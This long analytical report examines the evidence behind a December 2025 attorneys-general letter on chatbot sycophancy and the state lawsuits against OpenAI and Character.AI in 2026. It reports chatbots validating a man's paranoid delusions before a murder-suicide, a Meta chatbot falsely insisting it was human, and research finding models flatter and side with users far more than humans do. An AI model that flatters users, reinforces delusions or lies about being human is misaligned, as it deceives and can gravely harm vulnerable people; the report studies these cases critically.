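The Connecticut case fits the argument about sycophancy best. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The attorneys general relied on a local television report, WABC's *ChatGPT believed to have played role in Connecticut murder-suicide* (2025). Soelberg believed his mother was plotting against him, and ChatGPT repeatedly assured him he was not delusional. When she became angry about a shared printer, the chatbot suggested she was reacting like someone "protecting a surveillance asset",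 according to Fox News.

These exchanges are public because Soelberg posted videos of them. The *Wall Street Journal* reviewed nearly 23 hours of the videos but did not have his entire chat log, according to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database. The videos show that ChatGPT validated his beliefs. They cannot show how often it challenged them, or whether he would have killed his mother anyway. He had struggled with his mental health for years. Fortune (2025) reported that Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft two days after the letter, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's delusions and directed them at her.

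The death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man, is better documented, but it is mainly a case of a chatbot posing as human. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) draws on the full transcript, which his family provided. Wongbandue had suffered a stroke and was having bouts of confusion. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" repeatedly told him it was real and gave him an address. He fell on his way to catch a train to meet it, and died three days later.

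The chatbot did more than agree with him. He suggested meeting before they went any further and asked several times whether it was real. His daughter told Horwitz that it was fine for the chatbot to tell him what he wanted to hear, "but why did it have to lie?" The case also suggests that the permanent on-screen warning the attorneys general wanted might not be enough. A notice that AI had generated the messages scrolled out of view after a few texts, but the letters "AI" stayed beneath the chatbot's name, next to a blue check mark like those Meta uses to mark authentic profiles.

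The attorneys general cited the death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old Florida man, and their source was a local television interview with his father, WPTV's *Port St. Lucie father warns of AI concerns*. Taylor had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, and he had become attached to a chatbot persona while using AI to write a novel. According to his father, the persona told him that "they" were killing it and that it wanted revenge. Police shot Taylor later that month when he charged at them during a crisis at home. This chatbot also claimed to have feelings. It is unclear which company made it, because the father mentioned Anthropic's Claude while the station asked OpenAI for comment. The father also blamed the police for not sending a crisis team.

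The other two deaths were teenage suicides. For the 14-year-old in Florida, the attorneys general cited the *Garcia* order, which rests on his mother's untested allegations, including that the characters posed as real people. For the 16-year-old in California, they cited an NPR report on bereaved parents. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts. That allegation is closer to sycophancy, but no court had ruled on whether it was true.

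The letter's claims about chatbots that claim to be human were therefore better supported than its claims about flattery. The letter also said that people "without prior vulnerabilities" had been harmed, but the adult deaths do not support this, because Soelberg, Wongbandue and Taylor all had earlier mental or cognitive problems.

### Other harms and the survey figures

The attorneys general also listed "incidents of poisoning", but their source describes one patient. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) reports on a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital.

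The doctors of a man who developed psychosis after replacing his salt with sodium bromide never saw his ChatGPT logs, according to *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*. The clinical case report is therefore good evidence of his illness but weaker evidence of what the chatbot told him. ChatGPT allegedly gave him bad advice, but there is no sign that it flattered him, and the bromide caused his psychosis. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticised a newspaper headline for sensationalising the case. OpenAI responded to the case by pointing to its terms of service, which tell users not to rely on ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*.

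The attorneys general cited newspaper articles and a magazine piece as evidence of domestic violence, hospitalisations for psychosis and "delusional spirals". According to the headline of the article on psychosis, ChatGPT had "admitted" making a man's delusions worse. Such an admission is very weak evidence, because a sycophantic model tends to accept blame when a user suggests it, as Claude 1.3 did on almost every question in the 2023 tests.

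The letter's survey figures measure how many people use or worry about AI, not whether it harms them. The attorneys general wrote that 72% of teenagers had reported interacting with an AI chatbot, citing a report by ParentsTogether Action. The figure comes from a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's media group, which asked 13- to 17-year-olds whether they had ever used an AI companion, meaning a digital friend or character. Companions are a narrower category than chatbots, so the attorneys general probably understated how many teenagers use chatbots. The 72% also includes teenagers who had tried a companion only once, so it doesn't show how many used one regularly.

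Another 72% figure in the letter is the share of parents who reported concern about AI's effect on their children, from a source dated April 2024. The attorneys general also wrote that 39% of parents of children aged five to eight reported that their children had used AI, though not necessarily a chatbot.

### Experiments on agreement

The best evidence that a chatbot's agreement changes what people believe is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had decided they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these.

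The researchers then ran two randomised experiments with about 800 people each. In one, participants read about a quarrel and imagined themselves as the person whom most Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both experiments, some participants got sycophantic responses, and the rest got responses that did not simply take their side.

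In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues found that participants' personality, demographics and attitudes to AI made little difference to these effects. This supports the attorneys general's view that sycophancy also affects people who are not vulnerable.

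But being too sure that you were right in a quarrel is very different from psychosis. The researchers chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing people, and they measured what participants intended to do, not what they did. They also compared one chatbot with another, so the experiments do not show whether a sycophantic chatbot is worse than no chatbot, or than a friend who always takes your side. Researchers could not ethically run the same kind of experiment to test whether agreement deepens dangerous delusions.

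### Prior illness, selected cases and missing comparisons

Sceptics can point out that psychosis and suicide were common long before chatbots, and that ill people now use chatbots because almost everyone does. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Among that many people, many will become psychotic each month for unrelated reasons, and some of them will talk to ChatGPT about it. Journalists then report the most striking cases, and rarely those in which a chatbot persuaded someone to see a doctor.

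Clinicians share some of this doubt. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, described a patient whose psychosis was new, but wrote that it remained unclear to what extent the cases reported in the media were new illnesses or existing ones getting worse.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so even the smaller share was over half a million people. But OpenAI did not say how many of these users would have been in the same state without ChatGPT, so its estimates do not show whether the chatbot harmed them.

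Prior illness does not rule out harm by a chatbot, because making an existing illness worse is also a harm. A company that knows many of its users are ill has more reason to be careful. A transcript can show how a harm happened, even though selected cases cannot be used to estimate how common it is. Judging from his messages, Wongbandue probably would not have set out for New York if the chatbot had admitted to being software.

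The most serious gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison group, which OpenAI may be able to partly fill. In April 2025, it made ChatGPT more sycophantic for a few days and then reversed the change. Users had not chosen the update, and OpenAI had not proactively announced it. If signs of distress in conversations rose during those days and then fell, the type of people who use ChatGPT would be unlikely to explain the change. A few days would be too short to detect delusions that build up over months, but the comparison would still be better evidence than another news report.

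## Replies, investigations and lawsuits, December 2025 to December 2026

According to ConsumerAffairs, OpenAI said it was reviewing the attorneys general's December letter, "shares their concerns" and was improving ChatGPT's ability to recognise mental or emotional distress. Perplexity defended its record. Microsoft, Google and Meta declined to comment. None of these first replies accepted any of the sixteen safeguards. The companies could reply by the 16 January deadline and meet with Pennsylvania and New Jersey without making either public, so public silence is poor evidence that a company ignored the attorneys general.

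The next joint letter to an AI company concerned sexual images that people had made with xAI's chatbot, Grok, without the consent of those depicted. Thirty-five attorneys general sent it to xAI on 23 January, a week after the deadline. California had begun investigating the same problem on 14 January.

### The dispute over preemption

The attorneys general sent the December letter during a dispute over whether states should regulate AI at all. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), an article by defence lawyers at O'Melveny. A moratorium would have been a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

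In an executive order of 11 December 2025, two days after the date on the letter, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told advisers to propose a federal law that would override them. The proposed law was to exempt state child-safety laws, but the exemption did not cover the court challenges.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Trump was also mainly concerned with laws written for AI, while attorneys general usually sue chatbot companies under general consumer-protection laws that long predate chatbots. At least eleven states sued chatbot companies in 2026 despite the order, and nine of the eleven have Republican attorneys general. But the order's child-safety exception gives states a reason to build their cases around minors, even though several of the deaths in the December letter were of adults.

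### Kentucky sues Character Technologies

Kentucky, which had signed the letter, sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026, eight days before the deadline. It was the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) noted that the suit came a month after the letter, but Kentucky had probably started work on it earlier, because a month is a short time to prepare such a case.

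Kentucky alleges that Character.AI's human-like design makes children emotionally attached to its characters, and that children can easily get around its age checks and content filters. In one case, a child reportedly said about 50 times that she intended to die by suicide, and the company neither told her parents nor tried to get her professional help. The state wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits from the alleged violations.

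The deception claims look like the strongest part of the case because they concern the company's own statements and labels, not just bad advice from a chatbot. Kentucky alleges that the company told parents the service was safe and suitable for minors, but did not disclose that its characters might assure children they were real. It also alleges that some characters were labeled "psychologists" and "doctors".

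### Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive on 1 June 2026. His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, describes the suit as the first state-led one against the company. Florida prosecutors had already opened a separate criminal investigation after reading the Florida State University gunman's conversations with ChatGPT.

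The *Complaint* (2026) from the Florida Attorney General's Office has ten counts, four of them under the state's consumer-protection law. The rest are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (harm to the public at large). Uthmeier seeks damages, court orders against the practices, and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

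One of the four consumer-protection counts uses a standard from the federal children's privacy law. Uthmeier says OpenAI collects data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, and that this is an unfair practice under Florida law. He expressly disclaims any federal claim, probably because one would let OpenAI move the case from state to federal court.

Florida argues that OpenAI makes money from sycophancy because users whom ChatGPT affirms talk to it for longer, which gives OpenAI more training data and sells more subscriptions. Its main example is Allan Brooks, who came to believe over several weeks that he had made a mathematical discovery that broke modern cryptography. ChatGPT told him he would need a paid subscription to develop the theory, and he bought one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs. By Adler's count, the chatbot flattered Brooks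 in 91% of their exchanges and took his side in 86%.

Logs like these are better evidence than most of what the December letter cited, though they come from one user whose conversations went badly wrong. Florida's broader figure comes from a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That figure is less useful because it means little without knowing how often "yes" was the right answer.

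The evidence that OpenAI made ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose is also weak. Florida quotes the company's admission that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was explaining the April 2025 update, which it withdrew within days, but Florida applies the admission to GPT-4o generally, including the conversations of the 16-year-old in California, who died before that update. The fact that OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update would support Florida's claim better.

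The allegations about Altman relate to another of the letter's demands, that companies keep revenue out of safety decisions. Florida says OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat a Google release by a day, and tested the model for one week when it needed months. Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who asked for more time.

Florida signed the December letter, but Uthmeier did not mention it in the 83-page complaint. This is a little surprising if such letters are meant to show that a company was warned, but Florida had stronger evidence than the letter of what OpenAI knew. In a 2023 technical report, OpenAI itself wrote that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes if users gave it unsafe prompts. The company's knowledge matters because, under Florida's statute, a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

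### Subpoenas and more letters

On 12 June, a group of states led by New York subpoenaed OpenAI, asking about sycophancy among other subjects. Unlike the December letter, the subpoena was legally binding.

Some outlets reported that 42 states had joined the investigation, but OpenAI declined to name them, and the number is unconfirmed. They may not match the 42 signers of the December letter, not all of whom represented states.

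Other states were also preparing cases. By May, Iowa was investigating OpenAI, and the state's chief deputy attorney general, Steven Blankinship, had asked for approval to hire an outside law firm on a contingency fee. The firm would be paid from any money it recovered, an arrangement that lets a small consumer-protection office take on a very large company.

Kansas did not sign the December letter, but it sent AI companies its own, with a deadline of 30 January 2026. According to the Kansas Attorney General's Office, the state cited reports that AI had encouraged teenage suicide and validated self-harm. It asked the companies to show how they kept users safe and complied with Kansas's age-verification law, and raised the possibility that they had exaggerated their products' safety.

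Later letters covered other subjects. After a July hacking incident involving OpenAI's tests, an Iowa-led coalition asked the company to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests until it could run them responsibly, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office. West Virginia joined a Montana-led group that urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's filings especially strictly if the company went public, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*). By the autumn, several attorneys general had multiple complaints against OpenAI, including sycophancy.

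### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argued that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence. The December letter made a similar argument, but the states also allege that OpenAI lied about the risks.

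The suits differ somewhat in emphasis. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT encourages paranoia while pretending to be compassionate. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The December letter had made a similar complaint about secrecy from parents. West Virginia alleges that OpenAI misled the public into thinking it put safety first (Schulz, 2026, *AG McCuskey Sues Makers Of ChatGPT For Violating Consumer Protection Laws*).

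Iowa's evidence includes private lawsuits by parents, according to Opsahl's *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026). A lawsuit doesn't prove its own allegations, so Iowa will need the ChatGPT conversations themselves. The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

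OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep improving them. It said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. These figures are weak evidence against the states' case, because the suits are about users who became dependent on the chatbot or were in crisis, and a small number of them could talk to it for hours every day without raising the average much.

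### California's different complaint

California, which had not signed the December letter, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The suit is about cybersecurity incidents and is not a response to the letter. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

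California shares some legal theories with the other states. It accuses OpenAI of deceptive claims about safety and, like Florida, calls the company's conduct a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). A ruling on either theory could therefore affect the chatbot cases, even though California's case includes no complaint about flattery.

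### Which states sued

| State | Date in 2026 | Defendant | Signed the December letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 8 January | Character Technologies | Yes |
| Florida | 1 June | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Yes |
| Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana, West Virginia | 14 October | OpenAI | Yes |
| Arizona, Kansas, Nebraska | 14 October | OpenAI | No |
| California | 16 November | OpenAI | No |

Signing the letter was a poor predictor of suing. In these cases, seven of the 38 states that signed went to court (about 18%), compared with four of the 12 that did not sign (33%). Without California, the second figure is 25%. The numbers are too small to show that non-signers were more inclined to sue.

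West Virginia joined the October suits, but the other three offices that led the letter, Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Massachusetts, did not. The suits were also much less bipartisan than the letter, since only Arizona, among the eight states that sued, had a Democratic attorney general.

### The Meta cases as a model

The states have already used consumer-protection law against a technology company with some success. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta over harm to children on its platforms. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement, which ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. Meta also agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, Levy reported. Newsroom America reported that the states had won $942 million through this approach, a figure that cannot include the August settlement.

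The approach appeals to states for two main reasons. A state can accuse a company of lying about safety, which largely avoids the free-speech defence, and penalties for each violation add up quickly. If a Florida court counted a million users as a million wilful violations, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. A court might well refuse to count that way, but the possibility gives a company a reason to settle.

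The states have also hired lawyers with experience of such cases. The firm representing Kentucky played a leading role in the opioid and social media litigation, according to the O'Melveny lawyers. They expected other states to copy Kentucky's claims, although as defence lawyers they have an interest in making chatbot companies worry about lawsuits.

It is unclear how well the approach used against Meta will work against OpenAI. Eight states have much less leverage than 42, and Meta settled nearly three years after the 2023 suits. Chatbot cases may also be harder to separate from speech than a case about an app's nighttime notifications.

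A settlement would bind only the companies that signed it. Meta's safety measures did not apply to its competitors, and it quickly urged them to adopt similar ones. OpenAI has likewise said that it wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". That is reasonable, but it would also help OpenAI, a defendant, if its rivals had to bear the same costs.

### Three of the demands a year later

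**Outside audits.** The attorneys general wanted independent audits that regulators could review. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it works with external experts who review its policies and its models' behaviour. OpenAI and Character.AI also consulted organisations that specialise in teenage development when they changed their rules for minors. These consultations are useful but fall well short of the demand. A company can choose the experts it consults, decide what they see and keep their criticisms private. An auditor who reports to regulators is valuable mainly because the company cannot do those things.

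**Permanent on-screen warnings.** A California law requires companies that offer "companion chatbots" to tell users that they are talking to software and to have protocols for reducing the risk of suicide. The required notice addresses chatbots that pose as human, but it does not cover the risk that a chatbot may be wrong or may agree with users too readily, which also concerned the attorneys general. ChatGPT's break reminders appear after extended use, so they are not permanent, and they do not warn users about its answers.

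Companies have done more to meet the letter's demand for conversations suited to the user's age than any of its other demands. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave. In August 2026, it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. OpenAI says this version is designed to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders, and sexual or graphic content.

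These safeguards are only useful if OpenAI knows who is a teenager. In June, before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, Florida alleged that the free version of ChatGPT had no age verification, and that parents could use the controls introduced in September 2025 only if they linked their account to their child's. It also claimed that tens of thousands of children under 13 in Florida were using ChatGPT. ChatGPT is not meant for children that young, so a version designed for teenagers does not give them the milder conversations that the attorneys general requested for young children in particular.

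Character.AI took a simpler approach and announced that it would bar minors from open-ended chats with its characters. It still has to identify minors, so it promised new age checks.

There is little reason to credit the December letter with these changes. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in October Character.AI announced its ban and California's governor signed the companion chatbot law. The O'Melveny lawyers wrote that some companies had changed their practices to prepare for possible investigations, but did not single out the letter as the reason. When it arrived, the companies were already facing private lawsuits, a federal inquiry into chatbots' effects on children, and a lot of bad publicity.
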